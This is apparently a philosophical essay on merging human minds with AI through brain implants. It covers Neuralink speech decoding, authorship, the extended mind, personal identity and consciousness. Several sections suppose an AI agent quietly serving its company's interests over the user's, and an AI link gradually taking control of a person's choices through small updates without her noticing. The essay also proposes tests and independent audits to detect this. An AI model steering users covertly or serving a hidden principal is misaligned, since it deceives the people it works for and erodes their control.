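If each word had an independent 5.8% chance of being wrong, the error rate Neuralink reported for speech, a ten-word instruction would come through without a mistake about 55% of the time. An agent could often still work out the meaning, but one wrong name could send a private message to the wrong person. Neuralink's app makes it quicker to correct misread text, but that protects the user only if he can correct it before the agent acts.

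The engineers also removed a safeguard, the physical button that participants pressed to start and stop the decoding of their speech. The prototype instead detects when they are trying to speak, which helps people with ALS, who gradually lose the muscle control needed to press a button. But pressing the button also showed that the user meant to be heard. A wake phrase such as "Hey Neuralink" partly replaces that signal. Asking the user to confirm any payment or outgoing message would give better protection but would be somewhat slower.

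### Is the result really the user's?

Four questions help to decide how far a person is the author of what the combined system does:

- Could she have foreseen the output?
- Can she veto it in time?
- Would she endorse it afterwards?
- Would it have been different if she had wanted something else?

The table applies these questions to four existing systems and to the imaginary implant that makes an AI system's favourite option feel more appealing.

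| System | Foreseeable? | Veto in time? | Endorsed afterwards? | Different if she had wanted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech decoder | Nearly word for word | Yes, if she checks the text first | Usually | Yes |
| Copilot | The target, and roughly the path | Yes, if she can overpower it | Usually | Less likely as its share grows |
| Drafted replies | The general idea at most | Yes, before she sends them | Often | Yes, if she can reject every draft |
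| Agent | The goal, but few of the steps | Only if it waits for her | Depends on the steps | The goal would, but the steps might not |
| Implant that ranks options | Probably not | Only if she notices its influence | Probably | Perhaps not |

Foresight matters least, because someone who hires an architect can't foresee every detail of the house but can still look at the plans and reject them. Endorsement is easy to obtain and can mislead, because software that influences a person's preferences can also influence whether she approves of the result. Smith's delight with the carrots shows that he liked the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea was his.

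The last question is the most informative, but it has an exception. Suppose a copilot would have overruled the woman if she had reached for the wine, but she wanted water and it never intervened. She would have received water either way, yet she chose it herself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for an action even when they could not have done otherwise. She could still reasonably object to the copilot, because her choice would count only as long as she happened to agree with it.

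### Could the AI be part of the user's mind?

These questions assume that the user and the AI system are separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that kind of assumption in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

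Clark and Chalmers did not claim that every object a person uses is part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted the information in it when he wrote it down. Smith's app meets some of these conditions, but he had never thought of or written down the idea of a bouquet of carrots before Grok suggested it.

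Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two critics of the theory, replied that a close connection to a mind does not make something part of that mind. A diver depends on her air tank for every breath, but the tank is not one of her lungs. Another objection is that Otto must find the page and read it, while Inga just remembers. A constant AI link whose answers arrived like memories would largely remove that difference, so the argument for an extended mind is stronger for a merger than for a notebook.

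Generative AI raises a further problem because it produces new material, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept for this, between a person's intention and the extension of her mind into a tool. For example, an AI system might continue a drawing or a paragraph while she is still deciding what she wants it to be. The paper warns of a loss of authenticity, an imbalance in generative power, and the atrophy of people's own creativity.

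In a May 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Clark responded to worries about generative AI by arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems partly out of things outside the body, and that working with AI continues this. *Extending minds with generative AI*, a podcast episode about the article, also presents AI as becoming part of how people think. In an interview quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, Clark said that outside information "counts as part of your extended mind" if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects people to get used to this as AI becomes more personalised, but according to New Scientist, he sees a danger in relying on online services that may stop working.

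Clark may be right that the mind has never stopped at the skull, but that does not settle who is deciding. Suppose someone secretly rewrote Otto's notebook every night to route each outing past a particular gift shop. Otto would still carry the notebook everywhere and trust it completely, and the trick would work because he trusted it. If Grok is part of Smith's mind, a company can alter part of his mind by updating its software.

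### When a tool becomes a second agent

A tool starts to resemble a second agent when it pursues a result and finds another route if the first fails. Grok does this when it operates a computer for someone, but it is supposed to take its goal from the user. It becomes her rival if it keeps pursuing that goal after she changes her mind, or if it also serves someone else's goal.

Engineers could test for this by changing what the user wants and checking whether the system's behaviour changes with it. They could then keep her wishes the same and change what would benefit the company, for example by having one restaurant pay the company for each order. If the agent then orders from that restaurant more often, it is no longer acting only for her. Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controls Neuralink, X and the maker of Grok, could influence Smith's answers. There is no evidence that he has, but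 Smith would find it hard to detect a small change in the replies Grok offered.

An AI system inside the loop differs from the competing aims in an ordinary mind because the company that owns it could change its aims for millions of users in one night. A man who wants to stop smoking has a craving that works against him, but we don't call it a second agent, and it doesn't belong to a company.

In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) consider a computer that links several brains and acts as a "co-thinker", organising their thoughts and adding some of its own. They knew of no working applications. They worry most about interfaces that could create desires or intentions in a person without making their origin clear, and they recommend treating agency and responsibility as matters of degree. Treating responsibility this way makes sense for AI agents too. Smith can take full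 responsibility for a post he has read and approved, but it would be unfair to hold him equally responsible for a step that an agent took without showing him.

### How one side could take over unnoticed

An AI system could gain control through many small changes. In the example with the glass and the cup, suppose *a* starts at 0.3, so the arm moves at about 23 degrees, fairly close to the user's aim. Ten software updates then raise *a* by 0.05 each. No single update turns the arm by more than about 6 degrees, but after all ten it moves at 76 degrees. Each update might also improve the average success rate, so the engineers would have a good reason to approve it.

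The user also adapts. If the arm moves quickly when she wants what the copilot predicts and slowly when she doesn't, she may stop asking for unusual things. Software that learns from her behaviour would then have even more evidence that she always wants water. The same could happen with drafted replies. A system trained on the messages she sends would learn partly from its own suggestions, and her style could drift towards them without anyone planning it.

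A person with an AI link might give her own reasons for a choice without noticing that the AI system had steered it, because people can sincerely explain choices whose real causes they do not know. Zohny and Savulescu, who list psychological domination among the possible harms of merging two minds, describe experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When researchers showed a word only to the right hemisphere, the patient's left hand picked out the matching object. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the word, but when asked about the choice, the patient might invent a reason.

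Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore not enough. Someone independent of the company could occasionally switch off the AI assistance and compare the user's choices with and without it. Recording how often she rejects the AI's suggestions would also help, especially if the AI sometimes suggested something she was known to dislike. If she began accepting those suggestions too, her doctor would have reason to reduce how much the AI contributes to her decisions, even if she said she was happy with it.

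## Whether the same person remains

A woman who lets an AI system make many of her decisions is normally still the same person, but a deep enough merger might end her life without anyone noticing. The result could have her name and memories, and could sincerely believe it was her. Whether that belief would be true depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

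### Four theories of survival

According to psychological theories, a person survives through links of memory, intention and character. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish two relations between a person at different times. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last summer or carrying out a plan made a year ago, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of overlapping connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 20, and at 20 she remembered being five. So she is continuous with the child even though few direct connections remain.

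On biological theories, a person survives only if her brain or her living body does. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe a version in which thought depends on the brain and cannot move to another material. Closest-continuer theorists count the later being most closely related to the original as the same person, if it is close enough. The no-self view, which has roots in Hume and Buddhism, is that there are experiences but no self that has them.

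The table applies the psychological, biological and closest-continuer theories to the six cases.

| Case | Psychological | Biological | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads only | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| B: memory | Survives, perhaps with stronger links to her past | Survives | Survives |
| C: mood | Survives, unless her character changes drastically | Survives | Survives |
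| D: AI agent | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| E: constant AI link | Depends on how much of her memory, character and intentions carries over | Survives while her brain stays intact | Survives if the result is close enough to her |
| F: gradual replacement | Survives if the new parts preserve her psychology | Dies at some point | Survives unless something else is a closer match |

On the no-self view, no enhancement puts a person's survival at stake, because there is no person to survive. Susan Schneider points out in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, that people who hold this view may still want enhancement, for instance because they value adding intelligence to the universe. People who believe in an immaterial soul would need to know whether it stays with the enhanced brain, and there is no known test for this.

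Someone considering a speech or memory implant does not have to settle this debate, because she would remain the same person under every theory in which persons exist. The debate becomes urgent only with a constant AI link or the replacement of the brain.

### Replacing 1% of the brain a month

Chalmers makes his case for surviving gradual replacement with an imaginary man, Dave. Each month, 1% of Dave's brain gives way to a silicon circuit that does exactly the same work. After 100 months no brain tissue is left. Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout, which is a separate question, and argues as follows:

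1. After each month's replacement, Dave is the same person as he was just before it.
2. If that is true of all 100 replacements, the Dave at the end is the same person as the Dave at the start.
3. So Dave survives the loss of his whole brain.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the replacements kills Dave. Chalmers can then divide that month's 1% into ever smaller parts, until the objector has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. That is hard to believe, especially since neurons die in everyone's brain without killing the person.

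The usual objection is that this is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, so by the same reasoning a single grain should still be a heap. It is not, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Survival might also come in degrees. If so, each month's Dave would survive almost fully as the next month's, but only slightly as the Dave of several years later, and the replacements would kill him gradually.

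Chalmers accepts that one could hold this position but sees little reason to. We already know that one grain is not a heap, whereas nobody knows in advance that the silicon Dave is someone else. He adds that our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so if gradual replacement kills Dave, ordinary life may be killing us too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a person is a particular collection of atoms. It is weaker against a biological theorist, who can point out that food supplies new atoms to living cells, whereas Dave's cells have been replaced with silicon.

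Chalmers also argues from the stream of consciousness. Suppose Dave is awake during a faster version of the procedure. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his experience, so it continues from each moment to the next, and therefore throughout the procedure as a single stream. If so, Dave is still there at the end. Chalmers considers such continuity an extremely strong sign that a person has survived. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, however, he concedes that one could perhaps imagine a single stream that started with one subject and finished with another.

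If Dave survives 100 months of this, it is hard to see why he would not survive the same changes over a few hours, minutes or seconds. Speeding the process up eventually means replacing the whole brain at once. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces one plank at a time, while a replica built from scratch is a different ship. He would hesitate before letting anyone destroy and replace his brain in one step.

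### The man who stayed behind

Kurzweil expects to survive such changes. The molecules in his body come and go, he wrote, so "I am rather like the pattern that water makes in a stream". Schneider calls this view patternism. It holds that a person is a certain computational arrangement of memories, senses and ways of reasoning, and survives wherever that arrangement does.

Nautilus illustrates the difficulty with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When a doctor tells him the scan is over, he is still in his old body and still has the tumour. The android gets his legal identity, and Jake goes to live out his days in a colony on the Moon.

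If patternism is true, both of them are Jake, because both have his pattern. But they can't both be him, since one is dying on the Moon and the other is not. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

A scan that destroys the original brain faces the same difficulty, as Chalmers argued with BioDave and his digital copy, DigiDave. A closest-continuer theorist can reply that BioDave's death would leave DigiDave as the closest match. But then whether the android is Jake would depend on whether a man on the Moon is alive, and many people find it incredible that their survival could depend on a stranger's health.

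Schneider suggests adding to patternism the requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake followed such a path when he walked into the laboratory, walked out and boarded a spaceship, but the android's supposed life history jumps from one body to another. Under this requirement, no one could survive by being scanned, and the company's customers would be paying for replacements for themselves.

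Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi made a similar argument against uploading in 2012. Chalmers answered that some objects can move without passing through the places in between. Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in the eighteenth century, and he imagines the move happening the moment someone issued a decree. The example shows that objects in general need not follow continuous paths, but it is weak evidence about people, because a university's location is partly a matter of convention. Chalmers himself doubts that ships are a good guide to personal survival for much the same reason.

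His answer to their objection about gradual uploading is better. Corabi and Schneider thought there would be a dramatic moment when a computer assembled the data and a new being began. Dave's brain becomes 1% silicon, then 2%, and so on, with no such moment. The copying problem therefore counts heavily against scanning, but it does not show that gradual replacement kills anyone. It also has little bearing on a merger that involves no copying.

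Turner and Schneider also object to patternism because a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas people exist in time and cause things to happen. A patternist could reply that she is a running program, which is a real event in a machine. But two machines can run the same program at once, so she would face Jake's problem again.

### If identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people care about identity more than they should. Suppose surgeons could move each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and each half could support her memories and character. If only one half, left or right, survived the operation, she would have reason to think she had survived. If both halves survived, there would be two people afterwards, and she could not be identical to both. Yet both transplants would have succeeded, so it would be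 odd to consider the outcome as bad as death.

Parfit concluded that what matters is the original person's psychological relation to each of the two resulting people, and that this relation can matter even if she is not the same person as either. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the copying problem. On this view, Dave could survive, in the sense that matters, as both BioDave and DigiDave. This leaves awkward practical questions, such as which of them would live with Dave's wife.

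Chalmers has some sympathy for a more extreme view. He suspects that if there is no deep fact about survival, we have no special reason to care about our own futures as we do. He admits that he still cannot stop caring about his own. Most people presumably could not either, so anyone selling a merger will have to address that concern.

Philosophers as a group are more doubtful about uploading than Chalmers is. About 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, 27.5% thought she survives, and about 18% gave other answers. Yet in the same survey, the psychological theory of identity was the most popular, with 44% support compared with 19% for the biological theory.

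Some of those who favour a psychological theory may doubt that an emulation would be conscious. The wording also did not distinguish between gradual and sudden replacement, so the result does not show what respondents thought about Dave's case specifically. The 2009 survey did not ask about uploading, but Chalmers reports its results on a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. Among respondents who held a psychological theory, 67% thought the traveller survives, compared with 12% of those who held a biological theory.

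### A merger adds parts that do new work

Dave's circuits do exactly what his neurons did. If a friend asked him after 60 months how he felt, he would give the same answer he would have given with his old brain. The first premise is hard to reject because each replacement changes the material of his brain but not his thinking.

A merger is meant to change how a person thinks. An AI link would give her answers she had not worked out, and perhaps memories of things she had not done. Chalmers's argument can therefore show at most that artificial material need not kill her, not that she would survive the merger.

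Keeping each addition small does little to ensure that the same person remains. If replacing 1% of Dave's brain is safe, that is because the new part does the same job as the old one. A different part of the same size could change what a person wants. A review of the philosopher Nicholas Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping people, who wake with all their memories but entirely alien values. Someone who checked only their memories would miss the change.

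Chalmers discusses enhancement in one short paragraph. He imagines someone acquiring "a wholly different cognitive architecture" and thinks it reasonable to say that she survives if the overhaul proceeds one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He does not say how much continuity is reasonable, or what follows if the person at the end has almost nothing in common with the person at the start.

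Theories of personal identity also disagree about whether replacing the brain is more dangerous than adding to it. On a biological theory, replacing the brain is fatal, while adding to a healthy brain is safe, however strange the results. On a psychological theory, an exact replacement may be harmless, while an addition could end the person even if every neuron survived.

### What a small yearly change adds up to

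Suppose a woman upgrades her AI link once a year, and 95% of her psychological connections survive each upgrade. Continuity never breaks, because she always shares nearly everything with the person she was a year earlier. But her direct connections to the woman who bought the first implant fall to about 90% of the original number after two years and about 36% (0.95²⁰) after 20 years.

The 95% is invented, and the calculation also assumes that connections can be counted, that they all have equal weight, and that every original connection is equally at risk each year and never returns once lost. If half her connections were completely safe and the other half shrank by 10% a year, she would again lose 5% in the first upgrade, but she would still have 56% after 20 years. Which connections she lost would also matter a great deal, since forgetting the plots of old films is a smaller loss than no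 longer loving her children.

People without implants lose connections too. If such a person lost 2% a year, she would have 67% left after 20 years, so the upgraded woman should be compared with 67%, not 100%. A memory implant might even slow the loss. If one raised the share of connections she keeps each year from 95% to 97%, she would have 54% left after 20 years instead of 36%.

Suppose the machine joined to a brain starts with 1% as much processing as the brain and doubles every year. It overtakes the brain in the seventh year. After ten years it does 10.24 times as much processing as the brain, which leaves the brain doing about 9% of the total. This assumes that one measure of processing makes sense for both brains and computers, that the doubling continues, and that the brain itself stays the same.

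Her brain is doing as much as it ever did, so it would be a mistake to conclude that only 9% of the person is left. A scientist who rents a data centre for an afternoon remains the same person, even if it calculates far more than she does. The senses also take in far more information than deliberate behaviour conveys, but that does not make them most of the person.

What the processing does matters more than how much of it there is. An added part could do 91% of the processing by forecasting the weather and leave the buyer's memories and character untouched. She should worry more about a part that does 1% of the processing but adjusts how much she cares about her friends.

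### Agar's case for stopping early

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. An implant that helps someone remember an extra word or two from a list is clearly moderate, while a link meant to let them keep up with superhuman AI is clearly radical.

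Agar's argument about identity concerns people's memories of their own lives. According to a summary on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, he starts from the finding that people reconstruct events when they remember them. The brain stores an outline of an event and fills in the rest from the person's knowledge, skills and values. Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar guesses that the outlines survived but that Reagan had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

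A radically enhanced person would have the opposite problem. She could look up anything in her past, but much of it might no longer seem worth remembering. John Danaher, the philosopher who wrote the summary, gives the example of his own 120-kilometre bicycle ride, a real achievement for him that might look trivial to an enhanced successor. Agar thinks this change could end a person's existence, and that most people would be unwise to take the risk.

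Danaher asked why people could not change gradually, with each stage keeping a strong link to the last. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replied that slow changes can still be worth resisting. Becoming demented overnight is more frightening than doing so over ten years, but people have good reason to prevent both. This example shows that making a bad change gradual does not make it good, but it does not establish that radical enhancement is a bad change.

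Agar relies on what people already value. Readers love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and they value distinctively human ways of loving a partner. He does not think posthumans would be inferior, just as he does not think chimpanzees are, but given what he values, it would be a mistake for him to become a chimpanzee.

*Weak transhumanism* proposes reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones, which would avoid splitting a life into a "before" and an "after". Small steps give a person time to adjust, and to stop if she dislikes the result. But the 36% in the yearly upgrade example came entirely from small steps. Small steps protect continuity much more than they protect connectedness over the whole period.

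Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, objects on different grounds, doubting that enhancement would change people's outlook as severely as Agar predicts. Everyday experience offers some support for this. For example, a chess grandmaster can enjoy watching her daughter learn how the knight moves, although the game itself is trivial for her. But nobody has undergone radical enhancement, so both Agar and his critics are extrapolating from much smaller changes.

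### Growing up, dementia and choosing to change

The bioethicist David DeGrazia defended people's freedom to reshape themselves in work that predates Agar's letter. He thinks we are essentially living human animals, so a change of character alters someone's narrative identity but does not make her a numerically different individual. In his essay "Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation" (2000), he argued that taking a drug to become more confident can be an authentic project if the person's own values lie behind it, and that no fixed inner core has to stay the same.

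DeGrazia's argument is a convincing defence of someone who decides to become bolder and is glad that she did. It is less convincing when the enhancement alters the values she uses to judge it. The townspeople in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* would approve of their new values, but their approval is worthless as evidence because those values produced it. The argument is much stronger for a person who directs her own changes than for one whose AI system directs them.

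Growing up is a radical change that nearly everyone welcomes. An adult may remember almost nothing of being four and have lost interest in most of what she loved then, but her parents do not grieve as if the child had died. Transhumanists can reasonably ask why becoming posthuman would be worse. Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) examines how Agar uses the same comparison to argue against radical enhancement.

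Agar considers when people should defer to the judgement of their future selves. Parents do not let an eight-year-old get married, because they expect the adult the child becomes to know better and regret the marriage. That adult's judgement counts partly because most children want to grow up. Adults who do not expect radical enhancement have no such reason to defer to a posthuman who would find their marriages and favourite books worthless.

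But he accepts that this depends on what a person expects, and that the comparison with children would apply to adults who expect to be radically enhanced. Kurzweil, who looks forward to radical enhancement, could therefore accept much of Agar's reasoning and still go ahead. Merging with AI also differs from growing up in two ways that Agar's argument does not rely on. Parents know from experience how growing up turns out, while no one has that experience of a merger, and a company could change a merged person with a software update.

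Advanced dementia differs from growing up mainly in that few new psychological connections replace the lost ones. A child loses old interests but gains new memories, plans and friendships. On a biological theory of identity, a person with advanced dementia is the same person throughout, which fits the way families keep visiting her. On a psychological theory, less and less of her survives, which fits their feeling that they are already losing her.

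A person who merged with an AI might gain abilities as a growing child does, but lose her attachment to others as a dementia patient can. She would have new memories and projects, but her husband might find that she no longer cared about their life together. He would have reason to grieve even if she were happier and more capable than ever.

### Adding to the brain without replacing it

Turner and Schneider look for enhancements that a person could survive. They imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells an upgrade called Merge, which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Because nobody knows which theory of identity is true, they recommend "metaphysical humility" and advise customers to keep their brain tissue and let any AI parts supplement it. Someone who followed this advice would avoid the danger that biological theorists see in Merge.

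She would also need to protect her psychological connections. Turner and Schneider first consider devices outside the body. A lifelog, such as a camera worn round the neck that takes pictures all day, can help its owner recover memories she would otherwise have lost. This strengthens her connections to her past, and a brain chip might do the same.

But some philosophers think a person must also make her memories into a story of her own. If software selects the pictures and arranges them into a life story, she may stop doing so herself. Turner and Schneider describe the result as biography in place of autobiography. They also worry that a chip that constantly brought back old memories might encourage her to live in the past.

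They admit that a very radical addition could still end a person, even if it left her brain intact. Their advice therefore offers less protection to someone with a link powerful enough to keep up with superhuman AI than to someone with a modest addition. They want regulators to make companies explain the identity debate to customers, much as drug makers must disclose medical risks. They suggest counselling like the sessions that many American hospitals require before genetic testing.

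A counsellor could not tell a customer which theory of personal identity is true, but could help her keep track of what was changing. Before each upgrade, the customer could record which memories, people and plans mattered most to her, and why. A year later, someone who knew her well could go through the list with her and ask whether she still cared about them. If she remembered every item but no longer cared about most of them, she would have good reason to put off the next upgrade.

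## Whether conscious experience remains, and whose it is

After merging with an AI, a person could keep her memories and habits yet feel nothing. Nobody has a test that could detect this from the outside, so people who think experience would survive have to rely on argument. The best-known argument supports the view that experience would survive if parts of the brain were replaced with exact working copies. It gives much less support when a brain is joined to an AI system that may have experiences of its own, because theories of consciousness differ on how many conscious subjects there would be afterwards.

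### The fading-experience argument

Functionalists hold that a conscious system can be made of anything, as long as its parts have the right causal relations to each other and to the senses and muscles. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended functionalism with the same kind of thought experiment as Dave's gradual replacement. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) At every stage Dave's brain is a functional isomorph of the original, meaning that its parts still have the same causal relations. The argument runs as follows:

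1. Suppose that Dave feels nothing once his brain is all silicon.
2. Then his experience must either vanish suddenly at one of the replacements or fade over many of them.
3. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron can make the difference between a rich experience and none. Surgeons could turn Dave's experience on and off by swapping one cell back and forth. No known basic law of nature works so abruptly.
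4. If it fades, Dave is only dimly conscious at some stage. At a basketball game he sees tepid pink where the uniforms are bright red, and the roaring crowd is a distant rumble to him. But his brain works as it always did, so he still says and believes that the red is bright and the noise is loud.
5. He would then be a rational, conscious person who was wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, which is very hard to believe.
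6. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon Dave's experience is as rich as ever.

Chalmers says this argument makes one view more plausible than its rivals but does not prove it. He also thinks it differs from the heap argument, because he allows that experience could fade gradually and gives a separate reason for rejecting the stages in between.

John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out that he can't see, but he hears his own voice say there is a red object in front of him. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be having this new thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was calmly looking at something red, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the thought to the chips. This is a good reply, but it works only if the chips do exactly the same job as the neurons they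 replace.

People can be wrong about their own experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Dave's is not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that something has gone wrong with Dave too, because the process he uses to examine his own experience is malfunctioning. Saying that this process must be working properly because the chips do what the neurons did assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. Mogensen agrees that this is a weakness in Chalmers's argument, though he suspects that someone will find a way to fix it.

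A related problem is whether to trust what Dave says about his own experience. The argument is meant for people who don't believe the silicon Dave when he says he is conscious. They may wonder why they should trust him halfway through the replacement, when his words come from the same kind of process. He is at least partly conscious at that point, but nobody knows how well people can judge their own experience with half their brain replaced.

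### A halfway stage with no definite answer

Mogensen himself objects that step 2 leaves out a possibility. He compares consciousness to water, which is H₂O. A different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water. Similarly, an experience might be a pattern of activity across much of the brain that counts as an experience only if brain tissue produces it.

As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern of activity stays the same but becomes less and less clearly *brain* activity. No exact percentage of living tissue marks the boundary. So at the halfway stage there is no definite answer to whether Dave is having his old, vivid experience, though he is definitely not having a fainter one. He is therefore never dimly conscious and mistaken about it, and replacing a single neuron never switches his experience off.

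Mogensen shows that a biological theorist can reject Chalmers's conclusion without contradiction, but he offers no evidence that silicon lacks experience. His view has the awkward consequence that when Dave says at the halfway stage that he has a throbbing headache, there may be no fact about whether he feels any pain. Mogensen also has to assume that experience involves activity across much of the brain, which he admits some researchers dispute.

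### Do the parts have to be alive?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive, and that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critic's blog post, says his is probably the most developed case for this view.

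Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. A digital program's result depends on the order of its steps, not on how long each one takes. In a brain, precise timing, continuous electrical fields and chemicals drifting between cells might all matter. Some biological functions also need particular materials. A computer simulating digestion, for example, does not digest any food. If consciousness is like digestion, a chip that copied a neuron's signals could leave out something consciousness needs. Seth does not rule out conscious machines, and thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He also does not insist that life must be based on carbon.

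Chalmers points out that we don't know how neurons could produce consciousness either, so our puzzlement about silicon is no reason to prefer neurons. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he considers the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield's objection that neurons constantly adapt to new situations, and answers that a simulation could include the chemistry behind this adaptation. That may address timing and chemistry, but not the claim that being alive matters in itself. And as Mogensen notes, the fading argument could hold even if only neurons and similar cells can do a neuron's job exactly. Chalmers could then be right about exact copies, but no silicon implant would be one.

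Biological theorists also disagree about which feature of life matters for consciousness. Seth draws on the idea that brains constantly predict their sensory input, and he extends it beyond perception. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's version is mistaken. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades ambushing prey from his den, but to mate he has to leave it for a much less predictable world. Godfrey-Smith concludes that animals act to get things done, whether or not this makes their sensations more predictable.

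Other responses to Seth question whether any such feature belongs only to living things. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to life. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in his post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, says it is often unclear what animals have that computers lack, or why it would matter. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and says it is very unlikely that anyone can draw convincing limits on what could be conscious. A half-replaced brain would be one of these hybrids. Engineers can't know what to build into a replacement part until biological theorists agree on which property consciousness requires.

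On the biological view, living tissue produces experience. If that is right, an implant for speech, memory or mood would not threaten experience, as long as it left the brain in place and the tissue stayed healthy. A constant link to an AI system would also not create a second conscious subject, unless the AI was in some sense alive.

### Schneider's chip test

In *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider proposes an experiment. A surgeon puts a chip in place of a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience, while the patient is awake and can describe any change. If the patient reports that part of her experience has gone, and better chips keep failing in the same way, this would suggest that the chip's material is unsuitable. If the patient reports no change, Schneider would take that as a sign that chips of this kind can support consciousness.

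If the patient reported a loss of experience, that would be informative, although it might only mean that the engineers had copied the neurons badly. A report that nothing had changed would be much weaker evidence. Her speech depends on the neurons' signals, so the better the chip copies them, the more certain it is that she will say nothing has changed, whether or not her experience has.

Chalmers described a similar operation in his second argument, about "dancing" qualia. Suppose silicon Dave is conscious but sees blue where he used to see red. Between the original brain and the silicon one, there must be two stages that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but at which Dave sees noticeably different colours. Surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth in Dave's head as a backup, with a switch between the two. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on his desk changes colour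 for him, yet he never notices, because his brain goes on processing signals as before. Chalmers thinks this is absurd and concludes that the colours would not change.

It does seem absurd, but performing the operation would not show whether Chalmers was right, because Dave would report a steady red apple either way. Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right that people would believe this, but they would believe it even if it were false.

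The chip test also leaves most of the patient's brain alive. The chip might only pass signals along, as a cable does, while the surrounding neurons produce the experience. A success would therefore be weak evidence that a fully artificial brain could be conscious, and even weaker evidence that an AI system never modelled on a brain could be.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed testing a machine for consciousness by connecting it to half of a living brain. Each hemisphere normally receives the opposite half of what a person sees. In Watanabe's test, surgeons would disconnect the two hemispheres and link one of them to an artificial hemisphere, which would receive the other half of the scene. If the subject then saw both halves as a single scene, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was conscious too.

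This test requires more of the machine than the chip test does, because half of what the subject sees depends on it. She would also find out from her own experience, without having to trust what a machine said. But the living hemisphere might create the whole picture using information from the machine. Limiting the link to the kind of signals that natural connections carry would make this less likely but not rule it out. If she saw only half the scene, the cause might be a faulty connection.

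Everyone else would have to rely on her report, and half of the system producing that report would be artificial. Even a convincing success would not settle whether she and the machine had become one subject or were two subjects sharing what they saw.

### Whose experience would it be?

The philosopher Wang Huaping argues that mind uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload is not conscious, its survival is pointless for the person. If it is conscious, the experience belongs to the upload and no longer to the person. Wang thinks that consciousness depends on energy-using processes in one particular physical system, and therefore that nobody can copy or move it. The question is harder for a merger, because the original brain keeps working. The person's experience might continue alongside the AI's, or there might be only one experience, belonging to something new.

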